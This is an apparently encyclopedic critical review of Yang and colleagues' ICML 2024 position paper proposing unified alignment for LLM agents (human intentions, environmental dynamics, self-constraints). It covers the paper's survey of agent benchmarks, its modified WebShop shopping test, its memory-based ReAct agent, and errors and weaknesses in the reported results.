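# Unified alignment between agents, humans and environment: the ICML 2024 position paper by Yang and colleagues

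## The proposal and its three principles

Unified alignment for agents, or UA², is a set of three principles for designing and testing AI agents that run on large language models. Under these principles, an agent should follow what its user wants (alignment with human intentions), adapt to how its surroundings work (alignment with environmental dynamics), and keep within its own limits of money and time (alignment with self-constraints). Zonghan Yang and thirteen colleagues at Tsinghua University proposed the principles in February 2024, arguing that agents still do poorly in realistic settings and that methods often serve one principle to the detriment of the others.

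In *Position: Towards Unified Alignment Between Agents, Humans, and Environment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) support their proposal by reviewing existing agent benchmarks and methods, modifying a shopping simulator, and running a small experiment in it with their own agent.

### Publication

Zonghan Yang, An Liu and Zijun Liu led the project, with Peng Li and Yang Liu as advisers. The group posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 12 February 2024 and presented it at a workshop at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) under the title *Towards Unified Alignment Between Agents, Humans, and Environment*. In July it appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), with "Position" added to the front of the title. ICML allowed papers to appear at a workshop as well if the workshop had no archival proceedings.

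The word "Position" in the paper's title marks a category that was new in 2024. Kolter, Heller and colleagues (2023), the conference's programme chairs, wrote in *ICML 2024* that many of the field's most important discussions were happening outside technical papers, and that they wanted a separate track for papers that advocate a viewpoint. Wagstaff (2023), the track's chair, asked in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* for a clearly stated position, backed by reasoning and evidence, on a topic likely to start a constructive discussion. Reviewers did not have to agree with the position, and research that advocated none belonged in the main track. ICML (2024) counted 75 position papers that year and more than 2,600 papers in the main track, which had an acceptance rate of 27.5%. The organisers had expected a similar rate for position papers, but the conference's fact sheet does not give the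 number submitted.

ICML has since made its rules stricter. For 2026, it required position papers to include an "Alternative Views" section answering credible opponents, and to take a position that evidence could in principle refute. The 2024 criteria had neither requirement, so the UA² authors did not have to defend their framework against a rival one. In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, a separate team, Yang, Li and Liu (2026), used a language model to sort 191 position papers from 2025. They found that 75% mainly urged the field to adjust an existing practice, while 17% proposed a new direction. The UA² paper does some of each, since it faults current benchmarks and recommends a different target for agent research.

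### Agents, benchmarks and the three roles

A large language model on its own turns a text prompt into a text reply. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. A program gives the model the task and a description of the current situation, such as the text of a web page. The model replies with an action, such as a search query or a click. The program performs the action and gives the model the resulting page, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or the agent reaches its step limit. The user may write only one instruction, and the model chooses every action after that.

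Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Yang and colleagues modified one called WebShop, a simulated online shop from 2022. Each WebShop task is a written request for a product, and the score depends on how well the agent's purchase fits the request.

Yang and colleagues divide a working agent system into three roles. A human has a goal, an agent acts on it, and an environment (such as a website, household or game) responds to the actions. The three principles follow almost directly from these roles. Gaps can arise between the agent and the human and between the agent and the environment, and the agent also has limits of its own. Under UA², the agent should close both gaps and respect its limits at the same time.

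### What each principle asks

The authors use *human intentions* to cover the literal instruction, ambiguity in its wording, concerns about safety, and the user's profile, meaning standing preferences that the user may not repeat each time. For a single prompt and reply, this principle reduces to the ordinary alignment of language models, where developers train a model to give the reply that people want. Long tasks with many turns add a new difficulty. The agent can ask the user what they prefer, work out from the environment's feedback that it has misread the request and correct course, or do both. People also find it hard to write down everything they want, so the agent has to infer some of it from their earlier requests.

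*Environmental dynamics* are the rules by which the environment changes. The authors write them as a transition law:

s(n+1) ~ π(s(n), a(n))

Here s(n) is the state of the environment after n steps, a(n) is the action the agent takes in that state, and "~" means that the next state is drawn at random from the distribution that π assigns to that state and action. In this formula π describes how the environment changes, which can mislead readers who know reinforcement learning, where π almost always stands for the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions.

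Three things make the law π hard to learn. The first is partial observability, which means the agent sees only part of s(n). For example, a web page shows product titles but not the shop's ranking scores or its stock. Second, π itself may change over time, so an action that worked yesterday may have a different effect today. Third, the next state is sampled, so the same action in the same state can have different results. An agent that fails once therefore can't tell straight away whether it chose badly, lacked information, or was unlucky.

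*Self-constraints* are limits on the agent's own operation, chiefly money and time, though Yang and colleagues also mention battery. Many agents depend on commercial models whose owners charge for every call, and an agent may make dozens of calls per task. Yang and colleagues' concern is that budgets vary between episodes (an episode is one attempt at one task). A plan that suits a generous budget can be useless under a tight one, so the agent has to adjust its strategy to what it can spend. It should also reuse experience, because an agent that plans its fiftieth purchase from scratch repeats work it did during the first few. Another way to save is to train a small model for the job and call the expensive one less often.

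An example from the paper's own test can illustrate all three principles. A shopper asks for a 60-count toner that is suitable for sensitive skin and costs less than $50. The shopper's profile includes a line about loving animals, which the shopper doesn't repeat in the request.

The shopper stated some intentions directly: the pack size, the skin type and the price. The agent has to get another, that the toner should be cruelty-free, from the shopper's profile, and an agent that reads only the request can easily buy the wrong bottle. The environment's dynamics matter once the agent starts searching. If the shop reorders its results according to what a visitor has clicked, as the modified simulator does, the same query may return a different list the second time, and an agent that goes back for "the third item" may open a different product. Self-constraints affect how much the agent should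 read. Reading the description and reviews of every toner in the list would probably improve the match, but each page would add to the cost of the task. If the agent bought shampoo for the same shopper last week, it could instead start from what it learned then.

This example involves two separate amounts of money. The $50 limit on the toner's price is part of what the shopper wants, so a $60 toner is a wrong purchase. The cost of running the agent is a self-constraint. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other. It might spend $2 on model calls to find a $49 toner, or spend one cent and buy a toner for $60.

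### Whether all three are "alignment"

In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting a system to pursue what people intend or value, and alignment with human intentions fits this meaning. Alignment with environmental dynamics is closer to having an accurate world model, an internal means of predicting what each action will lead to. Yang and colleagues come close to saying so when they cite a 2022 proposal by Yann LeCun and a 2023 paper by Zhiting Hu and Tianmin Shu, which both recommend building a world model into the agent. Alignment with self-constraints means using resources economically. The last two are useful to an agent for almost any purpose.

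A program that tests stolen card numbers on shopping sites might predict exactly how many failed payments each shop allows before blocking a visitor, and do so for a fraction of a cent per card. It would do very well on environmental dynamics and self-constraints, but nobody would call it aligned. The remaining principle, human intentions, may not exclude it either, because the thief who runs the program is its user and gets what they want. The paper does list safety concerns among the intentions that an agent should recognise, but it treats "humans" as a single category and doesn't distinguish the user from the people whom the user might harm.

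Yang and colleagues have some fairly strong grounds for using "alignment" so broadly. They treat alignment as the closing of gaps, and an agent can fail its user through any of them. They also tie knowledge of the environment to safety, because an agent that understands its surroundings can be careful about actions that might prove malicious or destructive. This seems right. An agent that mistakes "Buy Now" for a link to a confirmation page will spend the shopper's money by accident, even if it has understood the request. But predicting that an action is destructive doesn't give an agent a reason to avoid it, since a vandal's agent would make the same prediction and go ahead. The reason has to come from the user's intentions, and knowledge of the environment only makes it possible for the agent to act on it.

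It may help to write the agent's task as a textbook decision problem (the notation is the standard kind, not the paper's): choose actions so as to

maximise E[V], subject to C ≤ B

where V is the value of the outcome to the user, E is the expectation over what the environment might do, C is the cost of running the agent and B is the budget. Human intentions fix V. Environmental dynamics fix the probabilities behind E. Self-constraints fix C and B. Leave any one of them out and the problem has no proper solution, which is a point in favour of treating them together. But the three do different jobs, and only V specifies what the agent is for. Using "alignment" for all of them hides this difference.

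The formula also raises the question of where B comes from. If the shopper pays for the model calls, a ten-cent limit is one of the shopper's wishes, so the self-constraint is really a human intention. If a company runs the agent and absorbs the cost, the limit is still a human intention, but a different person's. Battery life looks more like a fact about the environment. One could therefore argue that self-constraints have no content of their own and that each belongs under one of the other two principles. The best reply is that shoppers rarely say what an agent may cost to run, and a score that counts only finished tasks leaves out this expense, so a separate heading makes researchers measure it. That is a good practical reason to report self-constraints separately, but a weaker reason to treat them as a third kind of alignment.

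It is harder to say what "unified" adds. Yang and colleagues want agents to satisfy all three principles at once and to balance them well. Their example of imbalance is an agent that learns the environment well by sampling a huge number of trial runs, but runs up an enormous bill. The example is convincing because the excess is so large, but ordinary cases are closer. Suppose one agent buys the right product nine times in ten at a running cost of a dollar per purchase, and another does so eight times in ten for ten cents. The paper gives no rule for trading one principle off against another, so there is no way to rank these two agents under UA². One agent is clearly better only when it is at least as good on every principle and better on at least one.

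Most people would choose the cheap agent to buy a $12 toner and pay the dollar for the other to buy a hearing aid. The choice depends on how much the purchase means to the person who wants it, which is again a human intention. If this is right, the three principles do not have equal standing, and the rule UA² lacks for weighing them against each other would have to come from the principle about intentions.

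Disagreement over the word "alignment" extends well beyond this paper. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, by Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025), was one of 40 papers that NeurIPS (2025), another large machine-learning conference, chose from 496 for its first position track. It reviews more than 400 papers from machine learning, language processing and human–computer interaction, and concludes that the lack of a clear, shared understanding of "alignment" holds back progress and makes it harder for disciplines to work together. Shen and colleagues want researchers to define the term explicitly. UA² is a fair illustration of why, because it uses the same word for obeying people, predicting the environment and economizing on resources.

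Shen and colleagues also broaden the meaning of "alignment", but in a different way. They keep the usual aim of fitting AI to human values and add "aligning humans with AI", which means helping people and societies adapt their thinking and behavior as the technology changes. In UA², only the agent adapts. A shopper who learns to write "cruelty-free" in every request also narrows the gap between user and agent, but the three principles don't cover this kind of adaptation.

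## What agent benchmarks leave out, and the shopping test built to add it

### The review of 19 benchmarks

Yang and colleagues checked 19 agent benchmarks against their three principles. They first asked whether the agent has to infer what the user wants or receives precise instructions. They then asked whether the agent can see the whole environment, and whether that environment changes over time or involves chance. Finally, they asked whether the benchmark accounts for limited resources, such as time or the number of actions. Their review describes the field in early 2024, and researchers have since built benchmarks that fill some of the gaps.

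Five of the 19 are digital, which means that the agent works with websites, phone apps or online tools. Ten are embodied: the agent controls a body in a simulated home or a similar setting. Four mix the two kinds. A count of the authors' table gives these totals:

| | Digital (5) | Embodied (10) | Mixed (4) | All (19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent must infer the user's intentions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
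| Intentions fixed and stated outright | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Change over time or chance | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Number of actions counts | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Money counts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Seventeen benchmarks have no entry for human intentions because their instructions state the whole goal. The other two, WebArena and RFUniverse, have the entry "Fixed and Given". Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built *WebArena* from working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management site, and gave its simulated users different roles and histories. One of its 812 tasks is to find out when the user last bought shampoo. The agent has to search the user's past orders, but it knows exactly what it is looking for. Xu (2022) used *RFUniverse*, a physics simulator for household tasks, to test agents on cutting food, pushing water and catching a towel. Yang and colleagues don't explain why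 RFUniverse has the same entry as WebArena.

Thirteen benchmarks don't track cost at all. The other six count actions, which is a poor measure of what a language-model agent costs to run. If an agent drafts ten possible clicks and performs one, these benchmarks count one action, but the agent's owner pays for all ten drafts.

Yang and colleagues conclude that digital benchmarks lag behind embodied ones, partly because embodied benchmarks more often count an agent's actions. Robotics researchers have long measured quantities such as path length, because every movement takes time and energy. The other reason is that several embodied simulators allow vague goals, so the agent has to ask a person for details. In both groups, one in five benchmarks includes change and chance in the environment.

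The ranking is weaker than it looks, because the table seems to undercount the digital benchmarks that take account of limited resources. *MINT* (2023), one of the mixed benchmarks, gets credit for limiting how many turns a model can take with tools and a simulated user. ToolBench gets no credit, although Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, count a task in it as passed only if the agent completes it "within limited budgets". AndroidEnv, a simulated phone that keeps running while the agent decides what to do, gets none either. Toyama, Hamel and colleagues (2021), in *AndroidEnv*, warn that slow deliberation can hurt an agent's performance there and even turn an intended tap into a long press. Counting both would bring the digital total to two of five benchmarks, against five of the ten embodied ones. The main finding still holds, since none of the 19 benchmarks tests whether an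 agent can infer an unstated wish and none tracks money.

Some of the omissions were deliberate. Zhou and colleagues hosted their own websites for WebArena because live ones change without warning and block automated visitors, which makes it hard to compare agents fairly. Qin and colleagues built their tasks on more than 16,000 real online services. Because the services' behavior varies over time, they couldn't fix one correct sequence of calls for each task, so they used ChatGPT as the judge. It agreed with human annotators on 87.1% of pass-or-fail decisions. Fixed environments were also still difficult for agents. In 2023 the best agent completed 14.41% of WebArena's tasks, while people completed 78.24%. A benchmark designer could reasonably have waited until agents could handle fixed search results before adding changing ones.

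### The original WebShop

To show what the missing features might look like, Yang and colleagues added them to *WebShop*, an existing digital benchmark by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022). It simulates a shop with 1,181,436 products copied from Amazon and includes 12,087 written instructions. For each instruction, a paid writer looked at a product and wrote a request meant to lead a shopping agent to it. The agent types a query, opens products from the results, reads their details, picks options such as size or color, and clicks "Buy Now", which ends the task.

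The shop also holds a list of hidden attributes for each product, such as "waterproof" or "cruelty-free". Yao and colleagues extracted 670 of these from product titles and descriptions. The agent never sees the list, but the purchase is scored against it:

reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + price point) / (attributes wanted + options wanted + 1)

The price point is 1 if the product is within the price limit and 0 otherwise. The type match is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward for buying the wrong kind of product. It is needed because different kinds of product can share features. For example, butter and plant-based meat can both be "non-GMO" and come in packs of two.

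One instruction is to find black-and-blue sneakers that are good in rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost less than $90. The score covers two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the color) and the price, so a waterproof pair in the right color and price range but with hard soles scores 3/4, or 0.75. Success requires a score of 1, so this pair doesn't count. The agent has to realize that "good in rainy weather" means waterproof, but everything it needs is in the request.

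Yao and colleagues made the original search engine deterministic, so the same query always returns the same list and results are reproducible. They also tested their trained agents on the real Amazon, using 100 of the instructions. Their best-scoring agent succeeded 25% of the time there, compared with 28.7% in the simulator. For requests that state everything the user wants, performance in a fixed simulator therefore predicted performance on a live site fairly well.

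### Users with unstated preferences

Yang and colleagues created ten users and gave each one a series of 50 instructions, for 500 tasks in all. Each user has one basic preference, which corresponds to a hidden attribute. For example, all 50 instructions from the user who wants cruelty-free products come with the profile sentence "I cannot care enough for the cute creatures in this world".

The tasks differ in how much the agent has to add to the request:

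| What matters besides the request | Tasks | Example request | Hidden attributes that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The profile | 298 | A 60-count toner for sensitive skin, under $50 | sensitive skin, cruelty-free |
| Nothing | 97 | A nightstand that is easy to install | easy install |
| The profile and past requests | 105 | Eco-friendly face towels, "based on my purchase preference from history" | eco-friendly, cruelty-free, sensitive skin |

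The face towels show how a purchase history can reveal a preference. The request mentions only "eco-friendly", and the profile sentence points to "cruelty-free". To find the last attribute, the agent has to consult the user's earlier instructions. The paper's example has ten, for products such as shampoo, body wash, lip balm and a pair of trousers. Nine mention sensitive skin or sensitive hands, while the next most frequent candidate, "paraben-free", appears in three. Yang and colleagues arranged the instructions so that the attribute to be inferred would stand out from the other candidates by a margin of at least five.

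The scoring rule is the same as in the original shop. Suppose the agent buys face towels with no options to choose, and gets the price point automatically because the request sets no limit. It can then earn up to four points, one for each of the three requested attributes and one for the price. Towels with only the eco-friendly attribute score 2/4, or 0.5. Towels that are also cruelty-free score 0.75, and towels with all three attributes score 1.

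The test includes the 97 tasks unrelated to the profile because people with strong preferences also buy ordinary things. These tasks are a fairly lenient check on whether an agent applies a preference too widely, since the scoring formula doesn't deduct points for extra attributes. An agent that insists on a cruelty-free nightstand loses points only if that makes it choose one that is worse in some other way.

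### Search results that respond to clicks

In the modified shop, the search engine still finds the products, but two further methods then reorder them. Each method gives every product a weight, and the final weight is

0.8 × collaborative-filtering weight + 0.2 × diversity weight

Collaborative filtering recommends what similar shoppers liked. The shop records how often the agent clicks on each product and computes the Pearson correlation between these counts and the preferences of each of 30 other shoppers. The correlation is close to 1 when two shoppers favor the same products and negative when their tastes are opposed. A product's weight is the average of the 30 shoppers' ratings, in which shoppers whose tastes correlate with the agent's clicks count more.

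The diversity weight keeps the list from filling with near-copies. It comes from a determinantal point process, a probability model that gives sets of similar items a lower probability. Yang and colleagues used the algorithm from *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity* (2017), which builds a list one item at a time. After the first pick, a product with score q and similarity s to that pick has a value of q²(1 − s²). A toner with a similarity of 0.9 to the first pick keeps 19% of its squared score, while one with a similarity of 0.2 keeps 96%.

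A small example with invented scores shows how the two weights combine. Let there be only two comparison shoppers, an environmental activist and a bargain hunter, and two toners, A and B. The activist rates A at 0.9 and B at 0.4. The bargain hunter rates A at 0.3 and B at 0.8. So far the agent's clicks correlate at 0.6 with the activist's tastes and at 0.2 with the bargain hunter's. The collaborative-filtering weights are then

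A: (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75

B: (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.50

If the diversity weights are 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B, the final weights are

A: 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64

B: 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

Toner A comes first. If the agent then opens several discounted products and the two correlations swap, A falls to 0.40 and B rises to 0.74 with the diversity weights unchanged, so the same query lists B first.

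This makes the shop harder to predict because part of its state, the click records and other shoppers' ratings, is now hidden from the agent. But the order changes only in response to clicks, not at random. The results also follow the agent's clicks rather than the user's wishes, so an agent that clicks carelessly will get a list shaped by those clicks, whatever its user's profile contains.

ChatGPT generated the 30 comparison shoppers, with names, ages, jobs and shopping habits, and then ranked 50 products from a search in the role of each one. To check these rankings, Yang and colleagues compared them with the judgments of eight human annotators on five queries. The average NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) score was 0.871, and they concluded that the simulated rankings are close to human preferences.

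NDCG measures how well a ranking puts the most relevant items at the top. Each product has a relevance grade, which counts in full in first place, at 63% in second, at 50% in third, and less further down. NDCG adds up these discounted grades, here for the top ten places, and divides the sum by the highest total any order could reach, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

A score of 0.871 could mean good agreement or something barely better than chance, because the paper doesn't report what a random order would score. That baseline depends heavily on the products' grades, which the paper doesn't specify either. If ten products had grades from 10 down to 1, a random order would average about 0.83. With 50 products graded from 50 down to 1, it would average about 0.55.

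### Counting money and time

The modified shop also tracks how much money and time an agent uses. It adds up the official price of every call to a commercial language model and counts a fixed delay for each action, depending on its type. Yang and colleagues estimated these delays by measuring how long their website took to respond to each type of action. They used fixed delays so that a slow network on the day of a test wouldn't count against an agent.

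A short purchase, put together from these estimates, might look like this:

| Action | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Start the task | 0.1874 |
| Search for a toner | 0.5966 |
| Open a product | 0.2896 |
| Read its description | 0.2401 |
| Go back to the product | 0.2545 |
| Buy it | 0.1920 |
| Total | 1.7602 |

Opening the user's past instructions would add another 0.2645 seconds.

The total leaves out the time that the language model takes to respond. When an agent "thinks", which means writing out its reasoning before it acts, the recorded delay is zero. Yang and colleagues argue that the money count already reflects the expense of these calls. It does reflect their price, but not their speed, since a cheap model can be slow. If the model took two seconds to choose each of the five actions after the start, the purchase above would take almost 12 seconds, and the shop would still record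 1.76. The time figure is a weighted count of actions, much like the counts in the embodied benchmarks. AndroidEnv, whose clock never stops, comes closer to measuring the delay a user would notice.

The counter also only records spending. Agents in the shop have no budget of money or time, so the test can't show whether they would stay within one, as the principle of self-constraints requires.

### How realistic the test is

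Yang and colleagues call their shop a proof of concept. They added each feature only to represent one of the three principles, and they expect a dedicated benchmark to represent them more realistically. It is fair to judge the shop by this modest aim, but the simplifications affect how much we can learn about real shopping from its scores.

The largest ones concern the users. Each user in the test has one lasting preference, stated in a sentence that the agent sees every time, whereas real shoppers have many preferences that vary in strength and sometimes conflict. When past requests matter, the instruction tells the agent to consult them, and the answer is usually the phrase that occurs most often, so an agent could do well by counting words. A human assistant would probably ask whether the towels are for someone with sensitive skin, but the agent can't question the user, even though asking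 is one of the two ways the authors recommend for learning a user's wishes.

*APeB*, by a separate team (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar complaint about personalization tests in general. It finds that existing benchmarks often rely on requests that users have already refined or on simplified histories, whereas real requests are vague and real histories are noisy. Both criticisms apply to the modified WebShop. Most of its requests come from writers who were looking at a particular product and describing it for an agent, and its histories follow a built-in pattern.

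The shopping test leaves out safety, although the principle of human intentions includes it. Nothing in the shop is dangerous to buy, no seller tries to trick the agent, and a bad purchase only loses the agent points. Yang and colleagues leave safety concerns and random events to future experiments. A simple safety test could offer a toner that fits every stated wish but contains an ingredient the user reacted badly to last year, and check whether the agent buys it.

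## The authors' agent, the measurements and the results

### What earlier agents were built to do

Yang and colleagues used the modified shop to compare agents, including one of their own. They first reviewed other groups' published designs to see which of the three principles each was meant to serve. Most serve one or two. The text of the review lists four methods under two principles and none under all three.

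Designs that serve human intentions mostly rely on dialogue. HLA and MemPrompt question the user over several rounds. The review also includes CAMEL in this group, in which several language models play roles and discuss the instruction among themselves. CAMEL seems a weaker fit, because the models may clear up an ambiguous phrase but can't discover a preference that the user has told none of them.

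Agents designed for environmental dynamics learn from the results of their actions. Some retry a task after receiving a score, and others add records of earlier runs to the model's prompt or training data. To meet self-constraints, SwiftSage switches between a small, fast model and a large, slow one, while FireAct trains a small model on records of earlier runs.

Yang and colleagues sorted all these methods by what they are built to do, without measuring how well they do it. They then tested four designs alongside their own agent.

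ReAct (2022) is the simplest of the four. The model writes a line of reasoning before each action, and many agents with more elaborate designs build on this one. ReAct with self-consistency samples several answers and takes the most common one. Reflexion (2023) makes repeated attempts at a task. After a poor attempt, the model writes a note on what went wrong, and the agent starts again with the note in its prompt. LATS (Language Agent Tree Search, 2023) treats a task as a tree of possible moves. It tries several actions from the same point, scores each result and goes back to explore the promising branches.

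Reflexion and LATS are the review's examples of poor balance, because their repeated trials improve adaptation but use a lot of resources. Both agents also depend on being able to start over, which real shops don't allow. In a simulator, an agent can buy the wrong toner, see its score and try again, but a real shopper would already have placed the order. *Devil's Advocate* (2024) presents a different agent design, in which the model prepares alternative actions in advance in case its first choice doesn't work.

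### A memory for each user

The authors' own agent is ReAct with a memory. It handles a purchase in five steps:

1. The agent receives an instruction and looks through the same user's past instructions for the most similar one.
2. It puts the key actions saved with that instruction into the prompt, as a starting plan.
3. It works through the task in the ReAct way, reasoning and acting by turns.
4. If the purchase earns a high reward, a language model reads the record of the run and tags the key actions, meaning those that made the purchase better or quicker. It tags them all in one call, which keeps the cost down.
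5. The agent saves these actions with the new instruction. It also adds what it learned from reusing the old plan to the old entry.

The second step relies on BM25, a standard scoring rule for search engines that counts the words two texts share and gives rare words more weight. In symbols, the agent retrieves

q_r = argmax BM25(q, q_new)

where q_new is the new instruction, q ranges over the user's saved instructions, and "argmax" picks the one with the highest score.

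Suppose the agent has bought the cruelty-free toner for the shopper who loves animals, and its saved actions include a search for "cruelty-free toner sensitive skin". The same shopper now asks for a cleanser for sensitive skin. The two requests share several words, so the agent retrieves the toner purchase and uses the old search as a cue to look for "cruelty-free" again. The memory can therefore carry an unstated preference from one task to the next without anyone writing it down as a rule.

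The method fits some of the shop's tasks better than others. For the eco-friendly face towels, the agent needs a pattern across many earlier requests, but BM25 retrieves only the best match. The agent can still open the purchase history, as any agent in the shop can. The formula also has no minimum score, so if a user who has never bought furniture asks for a nightstand, the agent will receive a plan for buying something else.

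A more basic limitation is that the memory depends on the reward. The agent saves a run only if it scored well, and the score reflects the hidden attributes, so the agent learns after each purchase roughly how well it guessed what the user wanted. Outside a simulator, the user would have to provide that feedback. Yang and colleagues don't say how high the reward must be for a run to be saved. Their project page, *unified alignment for agents*, refers to "successful runs". If this means full matches only, then at the agent's success rate of 9.6% it would save about five purchases per user over 50 tasks.

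Later work gives another reason for caution. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *UMEM* that most agent memory systems improve how they manage memories but extract them by a fixed method, so they accumulate details of particular cases instead of lessons that carry over. Their criticism is of the field in general, but the shopping agent also extracts key actions by a fixed method. A click on one brand of toner could well be a key action in the run where the agent bought it and useless in every other run.

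### The alignment gap

Yang and colleagues measured self-constraints directly, as the money and seconds each task used. For the other two principles they compared an agent's reward in the full shop with its reward in an easier version. One easier version ignores the attributes that come from the user's profile or purchase history. The other switches off the reordering of search results. They define the alignment gap as

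gap = (R_full − R_ablated) / R_full × 100%

where R_full is the average reward in the full shop and R_ablated is the average reward in the easier version.

The sign in this formula looks wrong. The authors expect an agent to do better once the hidden preferences no longer count, but if its reward rose from 50 to 55, the formula would give (50 − 55)/50, or −10%. Every gap in their main results is positive, and they treat gaps above 10% as a failing, so they almost certainly computed (R_ablated − R_full)/R_full instead. They make a similar slip in an appendix, where they write that the hidden preferences are "not excluded" from the scoring of the version meant to exclude them. Both slips are in the preprint's second version, dated 14 February 2024, which is also the source of the scores and claims below. The ICML version may have corrected these slips.

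Even with the sign reversed, a smaller gap doesn't always mean a better purchase. The face towels in the earlier example can earn four points, one each for being eco-friendly, cruelty-free, suitable for sensitive skin and within the price limit. The easier version of the shop counts only "eco-friendly" and the price. Towels that are cruelty-free and within the price limit score 2/4 in the full shop and 1/2 in the easier version, so the gap is zero. Towels that are also eco-friendly score 3/4 and 2/2, a gap of 33%, even though they are the better purchase. The measure compares how well an agent meets hidden preferences with how well it meets everything else, so an agent can also narrow the gap by neglecting what the user asked for outright.

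### The scores

Each agent attempted all 500 tasks, except LATS, which attempted only the 50 tasks for one user because of its cost. All the agents ran on versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from late 2023. LATS used gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, to match its original paper, and the rest used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct-0914. The scores are therefore no guide to how a current model would perform in the same shop.

| Agent | Reward | Success rate (%) | Cost per task ($) | Time per task (s) | Intention gap (%) | Dynamics gap (%) |
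|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.3 | 8.0 | 0.013 | 1.716 | 11.7 | 14.9 |
| ReAct with self-consistency | 49.9 | 7.4 | 0.039 | 1.720 | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| Reflexion | 44.4 | 13.8 | 0.045 | 5.539 | 22.5 | 25.7 |
| LATS (50 tasks) | 52.4 | 10.0 | 5.508 | 125.935 | 18.5 | 14.3 |
| Authors' agent | 51.9 | 9.6 | 0.014 | 1.779 | 6.7 | 14.8 |

Rewards are out of 100. The authors set a limit of 15 steps per task. For LATS, however, this must mean 15 steps per attempt, because even 15 searches, the slowest action in the shop, would take only nine seconds.

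LATS has the highest reward and Reflexion the highest success rate, as Yang and colleagues note, yet later in the same discussion they write that their own agent "achieves the top performance in averaged rewards and success rates". Their agent leads only on the intention gap. Some of their comparisons of time and money are also wrong. They say Reflexion takes more than five times as long as other methods, but it takes about 3.2 times as long as ReAct. They say LATS takes over 100 times as long and costs nearly 200 times as much, but from the table, the figures are about 73 times ReAct's time and 420 times its cost.

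They also say their agent has the best balance across all the measures. This is a matter of judgment, because they give no formula for combining the measures, but the cost per fully matching purchase gives it some support. Dividing cost by success rate gives about 15 cents for the authors' agent, 16 cents for ReAct, 33 cents for Reflexion, 53 cents for ReAct with self-consistency, and $55 for LATS.

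ReAct is the most useful comparison because the authors' agent is ReAct plus the memory. The memory raised the reward by 1.6 points and the number of full matches from 40 to 48 out of 500. The agent was slightly slower than ReAct and cost a tenth of a cent more per task, although the authors present the reuse of old plans as a way to cut costs.

Eight extra matches is a small difference. If we treat the two sets of results as independent samples, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than a third of the time. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would be a more sensitive test, but the paper doesn't include one. It also reports no error bars or repeated runs. Reflexion's lead over the authors' agent, 69 full matches to 48, is less likely to be due to chance.

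#### Where the smaller intention gap comes from

The fall in the intention gap from 11.7% to 6.7% is the strongest result for the memory. With the sign reversed, the table also implies what each agent scored in the easier versions of the shop. The last two columns here are a calculation from the published figures:

| Agent | Full shop | Without hidden preferences | Without reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
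| ReAct | 50.3 | 56.2 | 57.8 |
| ReAct with self-consistency | 49.9 | 57.1 | 57.2 |
| Reflexion | 44.4 | 54.4 | 55.8 |
| LATS (50 tasks) | 52.4 | 62.1 | 59.9 |
| Authors' agent | 51.9 | 55.4 | 59.6 |

The authors' agent scores slightly lower than ReAct when hidden preferences don't count, 55.4 against 56.2. If it had matched ReAct's score on this easier version, its gap would have been 8.3%. Just under a third of the improvement in the gap therefore comes from the lower score on the easier version, and the rest comes from a higher score in the full shop. The memory may well have helped the agent meet unstated preferences, but by less than the two percentages suggest.

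An appendix has a more extreme case. The authors also tried three methods based on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing. One had an intention gap of 6.1%, smaller than their own agent's, but a reward of only 9.8 and a success rate of 0.8%. They left these methods out of the main comparison and warn that chance can dominate the gaps when rewards are so low. That is sensible, but it also means that readers need the reward to interpret a gap.

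#### Adapting to the shop

The memory made almost no difference on environmental dynamics, where the agent's gap was 14.8% and ReAct's was 14.9%. Four of the five agents have gaps between 14.3% and 14.9%, despite their very different designs. The gap probably comes mostly from how the shop orders its results. Reordering by other shoppers' tastes can push the best match down the list, and this will affect all agents that read from the top to a similar degree.

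Reflexion is the exception, with a dynamics gap of 25.7%, the largest in the main comparison, even though it used repeated trials in the shop. This fits poorly with the review of methods, which lists Reflexion among the designs that adapt to their environment but need repeated trials to do so. Yang and colleagues suggest that self-reflection may work less well in this setting.

The authors attribute both LATS's high reward and Reflexion's high success rate to trial and error, but they don't account for Reflexion's reward, which was the lowest of the five. On tasks where Reflexion didn't find a full match, its reward averaged about 35, compared with 46 for ReAct. A shopper who can return a bad purchase for free might therefore prefer Reflexion, while one who has to keep whatever arrives would probably choose ReAct.

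#### Were the comparisons fair?

ReAct with self-consistency cost three times as much as ReAct and did no better. The authors suggest that three samples were too few for a complex shop. A simpler explanation is that they sampled at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and at 0.05 it nearly always picks the most likely one. The three answers would therefore be almost identical, and voting among them would rarely change the result.

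The LATS scores are hard to compare with any of the others. LATS used a different model and was tested on only one user, so its results depend heavily on how difficult that user's requests were. Its 10% success rate is five purchases out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 21%. The small sample is understandable, since at $5.51 a task all 500 would have cost about $2,750, against $6.50 for ReAct. But with so few tasks, LATS's half-point lead in reward over the authors' agent is very weak evidence that it performs better. It would have been fairer to also score every agent on the same 50 tasks.

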